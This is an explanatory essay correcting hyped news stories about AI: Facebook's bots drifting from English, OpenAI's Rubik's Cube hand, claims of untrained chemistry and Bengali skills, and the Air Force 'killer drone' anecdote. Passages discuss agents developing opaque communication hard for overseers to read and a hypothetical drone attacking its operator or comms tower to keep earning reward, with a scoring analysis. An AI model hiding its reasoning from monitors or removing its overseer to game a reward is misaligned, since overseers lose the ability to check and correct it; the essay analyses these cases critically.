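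By this point writers were attributing motives to the bots. Thubron reported in *Facebook shuts down AI system after it invents own language* that the system "decided" English was slow and inefficient. Gadgets 360's *Facebook Shuts Down AI System After Bots Create Language Humans Can't Understand* described the chatbots as "defying codes provided". BGR's *Facebook Engineers Panic, Pull Plug On AI* said the bots were "deciding for themselves what was best" and that Facebook had "no choice" but to shut the system down.

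Batra had described people leaving English out of the bots' reward, but later versions described the bots choosing to exclude people. Efficiency may well explain why the shorthand spread once nothing held the bots to English, but it could have spread without the bots considering English and rejecting it. Nor were they defying an instruction, since the early reward did not depend on using English. Quoting Batra accurately did not always prevent the misreading. The Week printed Batra's sentence in full in *Facebook shuts down experiment after AI invents own language*, below a statement that researchers had closed the project.

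### What "shut down" meant

Mike Lewis, the paper's lead author, told Snopes, "There was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down". The team had stopped some experiments because the bots were not using English as people do, and had then changed the training, as anyone who trains neural networks does constantly. Mark Wilson, who wrote the Fast Company article, told BOOM that as he understood it, Facebook had reprogrammed the bots, which probably meant turning them off briefly.

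The dates also rule out the dramatic version of the story. BGR wrote of "the events of this weekend", meaning the end of July, but the paper had already described the problem and the fix in June.

Batra replied on 31 July in a Facebook post, which Netimperative's *Facebook seeks to calm AI fears after bots ‘invent own language’* (2017) reproduces in part. He argued that if "shutting down AI" applied here, it would apply to every AI researcher who stops a job on a computer. He called some of the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible". The BBC soon debunked the stories in the Mirror, the Sun, the Independent and the Telegraph, as The Drum's *BBC debunks spate of runaway AI scare stories in the media* (2017) recounts. IANS, which had helped spread the story, reported Batra's criticism on 2 August, but the headline in Business Standard, *Media coverage of Facebook AI malfunction irresponsible*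 (2017), still described the episode as a malfunction.

Some corrections introduced new errors. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) rightly reported that nobody had shut down an AI, but it also said the researchers had found and fixed "a software bug", when the software had done what it was rewarded for. The same article quoted Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher, who partly blamed AI hype on corporate laboratories that promote their results aggressively.

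The Independent later added a note to *Facebook's artificial intelligence robots shut down after they start talking* (2017), saying that Facebook abandoned the experiment because the programs "were not doing the work required", and not out of fear. The note corrects the motive, but the headline still says the robots were "shut down", and the first sentence still says Facebook abandoned the experiment, when it had abandoned only some of the runs.

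### The drift was real

The story resurfaced in early 2026, when AI agents on Moltbook, a social network for bots, appeared to ask for private channels that humans could not read. *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) attributes the two cases to different causes. The Facebook bots' language drifted while they were being trained with a reward. The Moltbook agents ran on models that were no longer learning, and were probably imitating what people and fictional robots write. Batra suspected that their training text included coverage of his own Facebook experiment.

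Kahn also grants that agents trained together with more reinforcement learning could well develop ways of communicating that people would struggle to monitor. Ryan Lowe, then an intern at OpenAI, told The Register in 2017 that such codes were a "very general phenomenon" and "nothing to be concerned about". He was right about two small bots dividing up hats, but his assurance is less convincing when people supervise AI agents by reading what they write. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) summarises research in which agents trained for task reward often developed efficient but opaque protocols, and attempts to translate these into ordinary language proved unreliable.

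A single model's language can drift too. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) study models that write out their reasoning and receive a reward only for a correct final answer. They prove that such a reward sets no limit on how far the writing can move from human language, while supervised learning does set one because its examples stay the same. They also prove that any cap on drift lowers the best reward a model could reach, but the proof does not show by how much, so the loss could be tiny.

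Sullivan and Koller trained three small models on school mathematics problems. They then showed other models parts of each model's reasoning, without the question, and had them guess that model's answer. For two of the three, reasoning from reinforcement learning was harder to follow than reasoning from supervised learning. The third could solve many of the problems before training and showed almost no difference. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift comes with learning something new, but three small models and one set of problems are weak evidence for that.

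Much larger models also show signs of drifting from ordinary language. *Can LLMs invent a "private language"?* quotes Anthropic's (2026) system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a report on the models' abilities and risks. During long runs in a few reinforcement learning tasks, the model's reasoning filled up with invented jargon, odd punctuation and emojis, but it usually returned to a more normal style just before the model used a tool or answered a person. Anthropic reviewed several hundred thousand training transcripts and found little sign of deception, so unreadable reasoning is not in itself evidence that a model is hiding something, though it is harder for people to check.

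## The robot hand said to have taught itself the Rubik's Cube

In October 2019, OpenAI released a video of a robot hand solving a Rubik's Cube. Several news outlets reported that the hand had taught itself to solve the puzzle. It had learned to hold the cube and turn its faces, which is very hard for a robot, but an ordinary program that involved no learning decided which face to turn next. OpenAI's announcement, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019), mentions this program only after its opening paragraph.

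### The program that chose the turns

OpenAI used Kociemba's algorithm, which takes a scrambled cube and returns a list of turns that solves it. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019), the research paper behind the post, says that existing software finds such solutions easily and that the team's own problem was "sensing and control".

The hand could turn the top face far more easily than any other, so the team divided the work into two kinds of step. A flip rolls the whole cube to bring a different face to the top, and a rotation turns the top face by 90 degrees. The hand received these steps one at a time, and a neural network moved its 20 powered joints to carry out each one.

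The network did not receive enough information to recognise a solved cube. Its inputs were the positions of the fingertips, the position and orientation of the cube, the angle of each face, and the target for the current step, but not the arrangement of the colours. If someone takes a solved cube and turns the right face clockwise, the top face clockwise, the right face back, and then the top face back, every face returns to its original angle but the cube is scrambled. The network would receive the same face angles as for a solved cube. It had a short-term memory and could in principle have kept track of the turns, but nothing in its training rewarded that.

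### What earned a reward

OpenAI trained the network by reinforcement learning in a simulation of the hand and the cube. The reward that Akkaya and colleagues describe can be written as

reward = (dₜ₋₁ − dₜ) + 5 if the hand reaches the target − 20 if it drops the cube

where dₜ is the distance between the cube's present state and the target, and dₜ₋₁ is the same distance one moment earlier. If a movement cuts the distance from 1.2 to 1.0, it earns 0.2. Moving back loses the 0.2 again, so the hand gains nothing by rocking the cube to and fro. Dropping the cube cancels the bonus for four targets.

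During training, the targets came from a random generator, not Kociemba's algorithm. When the faces were aligned, the target was equally likely to be a quarter turn of the top face, in a random direction, or a flip. Solving the cube was never a target, and a turn that took the cube further from its solution earned the same reward as one that brought it closer. The network therefore learned nothing about solving the puzzle from the reward.

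A separate network estimated the cube's position and orientation from camera images. OpenAI trained it by supervised learning on simulated images, using the cube's true position and orientation in the simulation as labels.

### Automatic domain randomization

A simulation never matches a real robot exactly, and a network trained in only one simulation may depend on details that are wrong. Researchers usually address this with domain randomization, varying simulated properties such as friction, gravity and cube size so that the network has to find movements that work in all the variations. They normally decide by hand how widely to vary each property. For this project, OpenAI introduced automatic domain randomization, in which a program widens the ranges as the network improves.

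Training starts in a single simulation based on measurements of the real robot. For each property, the program keeps a lowest and a highest value. It repeatedly sets one property to one of these limits and counts how many targets the network reaches before dropping the cube or running out of time. After 240 tests at a limit, the program averages the counts and moves the limit outward a little if the average is 20 or more, or back in if it is 10 or less. By the end of training, simulated gravity varied from 6 to 14 metres per second squared (on Earth it is about 9.8) and the cube's width from 4.9 to 6.6 centimetres.

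The program adjusts the difficulty automatically, but people wrote the fixed rule it follows, listed the properties to vary and chose the thresholds of 20 and 10.

Over several months of training, the team also kept improving the simulation, adjusting settings and redesigning the network. To avoid starting again after a redesign, they trained the new network to imitate the old one, so the final version learned partly by imitation. Altogether, the training took about 13,000 years of simulated experience.

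### How well the hand did

Akkaya and colleagues tested their best network on the real hand ten times, always with the same scramble. For convenience, they started from a solved cube and had the hand scramble it, which is about as hard as solving it. The full sequence had 43 steps, made up of 26 quarter turns and 17 flips. The hand completed the sequence in two of the ten attempts and reached the halfway mark in six, which are the 20 and 60 per cent success rates that OpenAI announced. Reaching halfway is equivalent to solving a cube that needs 15 quarter turns. One attempt ended a single step short of the full sequence, and another ended a single step short of halfway.

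Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely, since two successes are compatible with a true rate from about 3 to 56 per cent. OpenAI also writes that the robot "solves the Rubik's Cube 60% of the time", as if this were the overall rate, and only later explains that the figure applies to the easier scrambles.

Both figures are for a cube with sensors inside. The team rebuilt a commercial Bluetooth cube to measure the angle of each face to within about 5 degrees. Cameras tracked the cube's position and orientation, while a motion capture system tracked the fingertips. When the team used cameras instead of the sensors to read the face angles, the hand got halfway through the sequence in two of ten attempts and never completed it. The team had slightly modified that cube too, cutting a corner from each centre sticker so that the cameras could detect how far a face had turned.

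The learned part was still impressive. The hand sometimes turned the wrong face, turned it back and carried on. It could perform several flips and turns while wearing a rubber glove, with some fingers tied together, or while someone poked the cube with a toy giraffe, though it had trained under none of these conditions. In simulation, its first flip took about 5.6 seconds on average and later ones about 4. When the researchers wiped the network's memory partway through, its flips slowed down again and then sped back up.

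Akkaya and colleagues call this "emergent meta-learning". The network's parameters do not change while the hand is in use, so the improvement comes from what it stores in its short-term memory, not from further training.

### What the reports said

MIT Technology Review's *A robot hand taught itself to solve a Rubik's Cube* does not mention Kociemba's algorithm, which worked out the solution to the puzzle. The hand learned only the finger movements. It had no human demonstrations to copy, so "taught itself" describes those movements about as well as it describes AlphaGo Zero's play. The full headline adds that the hand did this "after creating its own training regime", but OpenAI's researchers wrote the rule that generated the regime.

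The article was more accurate than its headline. It said the achievement was the hand's dexterity more than solving an old puzzle, and it correctly explained that the simulator made training harder as the robot improved. It also quoted Dmitry Berenson, a roboticist at the University of Michigan, who pointed to "a huge amount of engineering here to make each new task work". As of April 2024, the article carried no correction. HotHardware's *OpenAI Robot Self-Learns To Solve Rubik's Cube With One Hand* repeated the claim that the AI had created the training regime.

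The Washington Post's headline said that the hand had learned to solve the cube "on its own" and "just like a human". Its story reported that OpenAI's researchers said they did not "explicitly program" the machine to solve the puzzle. That is true of the finger movements but not of the choice of turns. The Post issued a correction saying that OpenAI's research focused on physically manipulating the cube, "not on solving the puzzle". Gary Marcus, the psychologist who had disputed DeepMind's "tabula rasa" claim, quotes the correction in The Gradient's *An epidemic of AI misinformation*. He suspected that far fewer people read it than the original story, which is plausible, but he had no figures.

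Other versions of the error lasted longer. A story reposted by EISMD, apparently from The New York Times, said that OpenAI had built a system that learned to solve the cube "largely on its own". In December, Scholastic Upfront's *Robot vs. Rubik's Cube* used the same phrase in an article for American schoolchildren. A month later, Scholastic Science World's *Puzzle-Solving Machine* told them that the strategies the AI had learned let the robot solve a cube "in just 20 moves", when people usually need at least 50. This is the clearest case of the mistake, because the number of moves depends on the program that plans the solution, and the network had no part in the planning.

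Some outlets correctly reported where the solution came from. VentureBeat's *OpenAI teaches a robotic hand to solve a Rubik's cube* named the Kociemba solver on the day of the announcement. *Cube Controversy*, in a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explained in two sentences that the system had learned the manual skills by reinforcement learning and got the sequence of moves from an existing formula. The Next Web explained that an old algorithm works out the solution and "The hand just follows directions", though it gave the simulated training time as 10,000 hours instead of 13,000 years.

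### The argument over the title

Marcus blamed OpenAI. A few days after the announcement, he posted a point-by-point comparison of what the company had implied and what it had done. His main complaint was that non-experts would think the system had learned which faces to turn, when that part came from an algorithm devised in 1992. He also objected to the low success rate and thought OpenAI's post gave too little attention to the sensors. Wiltz (2019) reports in *Rubik's Cube Solving Robot Hand Sparks Debate in the AI Community* that Marcus called the work itself impressive and suggested a different title, "manipulating a Rubik's cube using reinforcement learning".

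Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the criticism "bad faith". Wojciech Zaremba, its head of robotics, answered in more detail and acknowledged that the results without sensors were weaker. When Marcus said the success rate on fully scrambled cubes without sensors was zero, Zaremba replied, "Not true Gary." But the paper reports no successes in ten attempts, which supports Marcus's claim.

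On the main point, OpenAI's defenders replied more convincingly that the company had not hidden the algorithm. Liang and Kurenkov note in *OpenAI's dexterous robotic hand* that both the paper and the post state that the project was not about finding the sequence of turns. The post names Kociemba's algorithm in its main text and in a footnote. OpenAI's launch tweets, which the newsletter Normcore Tech reprinted, also presented the result as a feat of dexterity.

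But the post's first sentence is "We've trained a pair of neural networks to solve the Rubik's Cube", followed by a mention of the robot hand. Further down, the post describes a simulation in which "a neural network learns to solve Rubik's Cube". "Solve" can mean working out the turns or physically carrying them out, and most readers will assume it includes working them out. The paper's abstract does not mention the algorithm either, although it describes the task as one of control and of tracking the cube's state.

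OpenAI was therefore largely responsible for the idea that a neural network had solved the puzzle, since a journalist who repeated its title and first sentence in good faith would have got this wrong. The outlets were responsible for not reading further, since VentureBeat had found the algorithm on the first day. They were also responsible for additions such as the phrase "just like a human" and the claim that the hand created its own training regime. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, wrote on Reddit that the company was contacting outlets to correct inaccurate stories, but as of August 2026 OpenAI had not changed its own title.

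Wiltz's article reports Marcus's objection but then repeats the misunderstanding, stating that OpenAI taught an AI "the rules and methods of solving a cube via simulation".

The distinction between planning the turns and carrying them out matters, although some people thought the dispute pedantic. Planning was the easy part, and the hand's dexterity was a greater achievement than solving the puzzle would have been. But OpenAI presented the hand as a step toward general-purpose robots, and one of its researchers, Marcin Andrychowicz, told MIT Technology Review that he thought this was "the approach to widespread adoption of robotics". A robot tidying a kitchen has no equivalent of Kociemba's algorithm to plan its next step, so a reader who believes that the hand learned to plan as well as to move will overestimate how much of that job the method could do.

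OpenAI later disbanded its robotics team. According to *Bye Bye Bots*, another DeepLearning.AI article, Zaremba said a lack of data had held the work back.

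## ChatGPT's chemistry and Google's Bengali: skills said to be untrained

In spring 2023, a senator and a television programme said that two language models had skills nobody had trained, though the models had learned those skills from their training data. Reporters made a different mistake about the robot hand, crediting a neural network with planning that an ordinary program had done.

On 26 March, Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, tweeted that ChatGPT had taught itself advanced chemistry. Three weeks later, the CBS programme 60 Minutes told viewers that a Google program had adapted to Bengali, a language "which it was not trained to know". Neither company appears to have specifically aimed for the skill described. But training a model to predict web pages and books also trains it on whatever they are about, so there was little truth in the idea that these skills were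 not in the data.

### Where the chemistry claim came from

An unnamed source told The Daily Beast, for *This Tweet Is Proof Lawmakers Aren't Ready for the AI Boom*, that Murphy had relied on a presentation by Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, co-founders of the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns about the harms of technology. Murphy's wording is consistent with a recorded version of their talk, "The A.I. Dilemma", in which Harris says that language models "silently taught themselves research-grade chemistry". He adds that people had discovered this only the week before, and that ChatGPT was better at research chemistry than many AI systems built for it. He doesn't name a paper.

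One possible origin is a study that Heidenreich summarises in *GPT-3 as a General-Purpose Chemistry Predictor*. The researchers further trained GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, on 15 prediction tasks in chemistry and materials science. They found that it could match or beat specialised methods, especially when there was little training data. That result resembles Harris's comparison, but nobody has shown that he had this study in mind. If he did, he described the opposite of what the researchers did, which was to train the model on chemistry examples.

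Murphy took "taught itself" from the talk, but "decided" seems to be his own addition. Harris had told the audience he was not saying these models had minds or goals of their own. Raskin had been more careful with a similar example. He explained that developers train models on text in many languages, then train them to answer questions only in English, and that sufficiently large models start answering questions in Persian too. In his account, Persian is in the training data, and the surprise is that the models can answer questions in it. Neither speaker made this distinction between the data and the unexpected skill when discussing chemistry.

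### Murphy's tweet, sentence by sentence

Murphy began by claiming that ChatGPT taught itself to do advanced chemistry. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which produced its own training games, ChatGPT learned mainly by predicting text that people had written, some of it about chemistry. Outsiders couldn't tell how much, because OpenAI had not disclosed its training data. The software engineer Grady Booch, another of Murphy's critics, called this lack of disclosure unethical.

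His second sentence, "It wasn't built into the model", is true in the sense that nobody wrote the laws of chemistry into ChatGPT's code, the way OpenAI's roboticists gave their system Kociemba's algorithm. But it is false if it means that OpenAI played no part, because the text the company assembled for training included chemistry.

The third sentence, that nobody programmed ChatGPT to learn complicated chemistry, is the most defensible. The pretraining loss penalises a bad guess about the next token in the same way whether the token belongs to a chemical formula or a football score. For example, the model lowers its loss by giving "chlorine" a high probability after the words "table salt is a compound of sodium and". This pushes it toward learning what salt is made of, though nobody has asked for chemistry in particular. OpenAI may also have used chemistry questions in post-training, which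 would make Murphy's sentence false, but outsiders can't check that either.

Murphy then wrote that ChatGPT "decided to teach itself" and made its knowledge available to anyone who asked. OpenAI made both decisions. It trained ChatGPT, and as Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told Gizmodo (2023), ChatGPT answers questions from the public because OpenAI gave it an interface for doing so.

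He ended by warning that something was coming and that the country was not ready for it. That political judgement could be right regardless of how the model learned chemistry.

### The replies

Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, replied to Murphy on Twitter that his description was "dangerously misinformed" and that every sentence was incorrect. The first criticism is fair, but the second is overstated, because Murphy's sentence about programming was roughly right and his last two sentences were not about ChatGPT's training.

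In *Thoughts on a Crazy Week in AI News*, Mitchell (2023) regrets her tone. She objected, she writes, because the chatbot has no agent inside it that decides anything and its training data contained plenty of text about chemistry. She reports that Murphy said in his defence that he knew AI does not learn or teach itself as a human does and had been using shorthand. He also accused his critics of trying to bully policymakers away from regulation, which Mitchell found strange because many of the critics, including her, wanted stricter transparency rules for AI companies.

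"Taught itself" can be defended as shorthand, and DeepMind's researchers had used much the same expression in a scientific abstract when they called AlphaGo "its own teacher". That defence doesn't work for "decided", because no step in ChatGPT's training corresponds to the word.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had advised the Biden White House on AI, told VentureBeat that Murphy's comments were "perpetuating fear-mongering". He wanted attention on automated systems that were already doing harm, and gave the example of Black taxpayers being audited at three times the rate of white taxpayers. He thought that Murphy was sincere but had fallen for an organised disinformation campaign, though he did not know who was behind it. The known source of the chemistry claim is a talk by two people who spoke under their own names and had described the Persian example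 correctly a few minutes earlier, so the error looks more like carelessness than deceit.

### Errors in the corrections

Vice's *For the Love of God, AI Chatbots Can't 'Decide' to Do Anything* quotes a note that Twitter users attached to Murphy's tweet. They called ChatGPT "a system of averages" and wrote that what it does "is not actual learning".

The word "averages" is partly accurate. Training lowers the average loss over a very large amount of text, and the model does best when it gives each continuation of a phrase a probability close to its frequency in the data. If a phrase occurs 100 times and "water" follows it 70 times, the best probability for "water" is about 0.7. But most questions that people type into a chatbot are long enough to be new, so the data contains no continuations of them to average, and the model has to apply what it learned from other texts. A plain average of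 the training text would also produce the same next word for every question.

"Not actual learning" is wrong in the ordinary technical sense of "learning". Training changed the model's parameters, and the trained model predicts chemistry texts far better than the randomly initialized model OpenAI started with. If the users meant that ChatGPT doesn't understand chemistry as a chemist does, that is a separate claim, which isn't settled by how the model acquired its chemistry.

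Vice also wrongly attributed ChatGPT's chemistry to "in-context learning", a model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt. A prompt can show the model what sort of answer the user wants, but a question about how two substances react doesn't contain the chemistry needed to answer it, so the model must have learned that in training.

The Daily Beast was right that ChatGPT did not teach itself chemistry, but it gave a poor reason. It said ChatGPT couldn't teach itself anything because it was a predictive text bot like the one on a phone. Two later systems, Absolute Zero Reasoner and DeepSeek's R1-Zero, also started out as text predictors, and both improved by training on their own attempts. Whether a system can do that depends on the training procedure people build around it.

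### Who said what on 60 Minutes

Three people spoke one after another in the 16 April broadcast, and later reports mixed them up. CBS correspondent Scott Pelley introduced "emergent properties" by saying that some AI systems were teaching themselves skills nobody expected them to have. He gave the example of a Google program that, he said, was not trained to know the language of Bangladesh but adapted "on its own" after someone prompted it in that language.

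James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, then said that after "very few amounts of prompting in Bengali" the program could "translate all of Bengali", according to the transcript in CBS News' *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?* (2023). He did not say what the program had or hadn't seen in training. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, spoke last and did not mention Bengali. He said that people in the field call one aspect of these systems a "black box" because they can't always tell why a model gave a particular answer.

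So only Pelley said that Google had not trained the program on Bengali. The programme's Twitter account repeated his claim in a post, preserved by Futurism, about a foreign language the AI program "was never trained to know". Yet earlier in the broadcast, Pelley had relayed Manyika's explanation that Bard, Google's chatbot, had read nearly everything on the internet, and Manyika had described how it learned to predict the next word. From these statements, a viewer could have guessed that a Google language model would have seen Bengali.

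CBS's transcript prints Pelley's narration without his name, which may have contributed to the confusion that followed. Rev's transcript, *Google's Developers on the Future of AI on 60 Minutes Transcript*, labels the sentence as narration. The Business Standard's *Google AI teaches itself Bangla* and Analytics India Magazine's *Did Google Bard Really Learn Bengali On its Own?* both attributed it word for word to Pichai and named the program as Bard. Joshua Young of The Post Millennial likewise reported Pichai as saying that Bard had learned to translate Bengali without a programmer teaching it the language. Quartz attributed the claim to Manyika. These reports presented a presenter's paraphrase as an admission by the company that built the system.

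When the clip recirculated in February 2026, NDTV's *Amid Claims Around Sentient AI, Sundar Pichai's Comment On Models "Unexpected Capabilities" Viral Again* (2026) still attributed the Bengali example to Pichai, but explained that Google had already trained the model on a huge multilingual dataset.

The program was PaLM, not Bard, a CBS spokesperson told The Daily Beast. Google had shown PaLM, a language model, in 2022, and its technology later went into Bard. The broadcast did not name PaLM, so viewers had no easy way to look up its training data.

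### How much Bengali PaLM had seen

Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face who had once co-led Google's AI ethics team, did look it up. (She is not related to Melanie Mitchell.) She pointed out that Google's own paper on PaLM lists Bengali among the training languages, at 0.026 per cent of the data, as BuzzFeed News reported. PaLM trained on 780 billion tokens, so the amount is

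780,000,000,000 × 0.00026 ≈ 203,000,000

The Daily Beast gives a similar figure, roughly 194 million tokens, from the datasheet in the same paper. If a long novel is 200,000 tokens, 200 million tokens is about a thousand novels.

*Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* (2022), a study by researchers at Google and several universities, gives a lower figure for Bengali's share, 0.006 per cent, which would be about 47 million tokens. It does not explain the difference. Even the lower figure is far more Bengali than anyone could put in a few prompts.

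Another critic, the MIT researcher M. Alex O. Vasilescu, tweeted that an AI could respond in Bengali only if Bengali had "contaminated" its training data or it had trained on a related language. "Contaminated" suggests an accident, but Google had reported Bengali in its data table.

Jason Post, a Google spokesperson, told BuzzFeed News that the company had never claimed otherwise. He said Google had trained PaLM to complete sentences in many languages, including Bengali, but had not trained it to translate or answer questions, which it had learned to do "on its own". This description is much better than Pelley's because it separates the training data from the training objective. Google had not always been so careful. In *Understanding the world through language*, a post on its website, it wrote that PaLM could answer questions "in new languages", which makes it sound as if the model's training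 data had not included them. When Pichai demonstrated PaLM in 2022, he said that it had "never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English", meaning sentences paired with their translations.

That last claim was false. A month after the broadcast, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) published *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, which describes a search of PaLM's training data for text that mixed English with another language. The researchers, two of whom worked at Google, divided the data into passages of up to 2,048 tokens and used software to identify the language of each word. Where a passage contained two languages, a second program looked for pairs of sentences with nearly the same meaning.

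The team counted 826,933 passages in Bengali alone and 64,012 that combined it with English. Of the mixed passages, 16,138 contained at least one translated sentence, for a total of 43,046 translation pairs. In two cases the label "Bengali:" came before the translation, a format researchers commonly use to prompt a model to translate. The software makes mistakes, and the team checked its language detection by hand only for French, so the exact count is uncertain. But even if most of the 43,046 pairs were errors, Pichai's "never" would still be wrong.

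He may well have believed it. Nobody had put the translations there on purpose, and finding them took a research project.

### What a few prompts can do

Manyika's remark about "very few amounts of prompting" had a factual basis. Briakou and colleagues had PaLM translate about a thousand English sentences into Bengali with different prompts. They scored the translations with chrF, a 0-to-100 measure of how many short strings of characters a translation shares with a human one.

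| Prompt | Translation score | Answers in the right language |
|---|---|---|
| Language names in English, no examples | 27.8 | 66.5% |
| "Bengali" written in Bengali, no examples | 43.5 | 99.5% |
| Language names in English, five examples | 47.2 | 100% |

With the first prompt, PaLM answered in the wrong language a third of the time. Adding five sample translations fixed that and raised the score by 19.4 points. But writing the language's name in Bengali, with no samples, raised it by 15.7 points. One word can't teach a model Bengali vocabulary or grammar, so PaLM must have had most of the skill already, and the prompt led it to use that skill. Margaret Mitchell had already argued that a model trained on Bengali will start using the Bengali it knows when someone prompts it in the language. Pelley, by contrast, described the prompt as the moment when the program adapted.

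The same results cast doubt on Manyika's phrase "all of Bengali". Bender asked what it meant and how Google had tested it. Given five examples, PaLM scored 47.2 for Bengali and 70.7 for French. Scores in different scripts aren't strictly comparable, but a gap that large doesn't support the idea that the model had mastered Bengali.

### What was surprising

Google's defenders have a good case that PaLM did more with its Bengali training data than anyone had reason to expect. *Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* describes a test of 250 school mathematics problems, which professional translators put into ten languages. Given a few worked examples and prompted to write out its reasoning, PaLM solved 46.0 per cent of the problems in Bengali and 46.4 per cent in French, although by the paper's figures it had trained on 550 times as much French. GPT-3 solved 6.4 per cent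 in Bengali on the same test.

PaLM can't have learned all of that arithmetic from Bengali pages. The researchers conclude that it carried over much of what it had learned in other languages. They also found that smaller versions of PaLM did poorly with the same amount of text in each language, so the improvement came with a larger model and more computing used to train it, not from extra Bengali text.

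Translation is harder to judge, because PaLM's training data included examples of it. To measure how much those examples mattered, Briakou and colleagues trained smaller models on samples of PaLM's data, removing one kind of text after another and replacing it each time with other text. Their larger model, which had 8 billion parameters compared with PaLM's 540 billion, scored 47.7 when translating from English into French, German, Spanish and Italian with five examples in the prompt. It scored 44.7 when trained without the passages that contained translations, and 25.8 when the team also removed nearly all text in other languages.

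In a group of 29 less common languages that included Bengali, the model scored 8.8 when trained on all the data, 8.3 when the translations were removed and 2.2 when the text in other languages was removed. A model that scores 8.8 can barely translate, so these figures are weak evidence about full-sized PaLM, which averaged 47.4 on the same group. Still, the results partly support both sides. The accidental translations helped the larger of the two small models less than the smaller one, so Post had reason to call PaLM's translation an achievement. The text in other languages helped much more than the translations did, as one would expect from Margaret Mitchell's argument.

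Pelley's remark that "How this happens is not well understood" was reasonable, because researchers could say that PaLM had carried skills from one language to another, but not exactly how. His mistake was the example, which suggested that the unexplained part was how the model could know any Bengali, rather than how it used the Bengali it knew.

The word "emergent" made this easier. In the mathematics study, it means that a skill is missing from smaller models and appears in larger ones, whether or not the training data included examples of it. Pelley used it to describe machines that teach themselves. Bender went too far the other way when she tweeted that "emergent properties" seemed to be a respectable way of saying AGI, or artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that could match people at most tasks. Some companies may use the term that way, but a researcher can report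 that translation appears only above a certain model size without meaning that the model is AGI.

CBS did not comment on the record when BuzzFeed News asked about the criticism. An editor's note on its online transcript says only that CBS edited the text to match the video, and the transcript still includes the sentence about the language of Bangladesh.

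## The Air Force drone that was never trained

On 1 June 2023, about six weeks after the 60 Minutes broadcast, news sites reported that an American military drone had killed its operator in a simulation because the operator kept it from earning points. The drone, the simulation and the points were all imaginary, so nobody could look up the drone's training the way Margaret Mitchell could look up PaLM's. An Air Force colonel had told the story at a conference as if it had happened, and he withdrew it by the next day.

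### The talk in London

Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at an air combat summit held in London on 23 and 24 May. He was a credible source because he had helped develop a system that keeps F-16 fighters from flying into the ground, and he was working on F-16s that fly themselves.

His story appeared near the end of the Royal Aeronautical Society's *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, a long report on a conference with almost 70 speakers, under a heading about whether Skynet, the murderous AI of the Terminator films, was already here. According to the report, a drone in "one simulated test" had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human giving the final go-ahead. Training had "reinforced" that destroying the sites was the preferred option. The AI then "decided" that the human's refusals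 were interfering with its mission, and attacked the operator.

The report quoted Hamilton as saying that the drone "got its points by killing that threat" and that the operator sometimes stopped it. He then described a second round of training: "You're gonna lose points if you do that." After that, he said, the drone left the operator alone and destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

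Few news stories about AI describe a reward in this much detail, and the detail probably made the story more convincing. Hamilton also said "we" throughout, as in "We were training it in simulation", so readers had no reason to think he was describing something imaginary.

### A day of headlines

Excerpts from the report spread on Twitter. Vice's *AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, Kills Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test* drew tens of thousands of social media interactions within hours, according to a fact check by the British broadcaster Channel 4. Vice had asked Hamilton's test wing for comment but published before hearing back. The first version of the Guardian's *AI-controlled US military drone ‘kills’ its operator in simulated test* (2023) appeared without a reply from the Air Force or the Society. The evidence for the experiment was therefore one conference report, though Vice also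 notes that the Society initially said Hamilton had meant a simulated test with points, not a live one.

Vice logged its corrections. At 8:37 on the evening of 1 June, it put quotation marks around "kills" to make clear that nobody had died. It added the Air Force's denial at 12:55 the next morning and Hamilton's retraction at 7:30.

Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023) quotes the denial by Ann Stefanek, an Air Force spokesperson, who said that the service "has not conducted any such AI-drone simulations" and that Hamilton's comments were "taken out of context and were meant to be anecdotal". Her explanation of the comments is poor, because an anecdote is usually about something that happened, and the context, which includes "we were training it", supports the way reporters read him.

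Hamilton was clearer, telling the Society that he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment," he said, adding that nobody would need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible.

Before Hamilton's retraction, the Air Force's denial was open to some doubt. The War Zone, in *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator*, pointed out that headquarters might not know about an obscure test at Hamilton's base in Florida. But Hamilton was the only source for the test, and he then said that the Air Force had never tried anything like it with weaponised AI, "real or simulated". Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) acknowledges that outsiders can't check every simulation the military has run, but nothing now suggests that this one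 took place. In a later case, an AI agent did mine cryptocurrency, as its developers reported, and only the reward was guesswork.

### What the points would have to be

Hamilton gave no numbers. If each mission had ten missile sites, destroying a site earned ten points, and the operator vetoed three strikes, a drone that obeyed would score 70, compared with 100 if nobody stopped it. The vetoes would lower the score by 30 points.

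That alone doesn't give the drone a reason to attack the operator. If it could still fire after a veto, it would score 100 by ignoring the operator. For an attack to raise the score, a veto has to block the shot, and the operator's death has to remove the block. If the drone needs a "yes" before each strike, as Hamilton's account suggests, a dead operator can't give one and the drone scores nothing. Killing the operator therefore raises the score only if the drone is allowed to fire whenever it hasn't received a veto. The drone must also be able to fire at the operator without the operator's approval.

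Under those assumptions, the scores for a whole mission are as follows.

| Scoring rule | Drone obeys | Drone kills the operator first | Drone destroys the tower first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points per site destroyed | 70 | 100 | 100 |
| The same, minus 50 for killing the operator | 70 | 50 | 100 |
| 10 points per site the operator approved | 70 | 0 | 0 |

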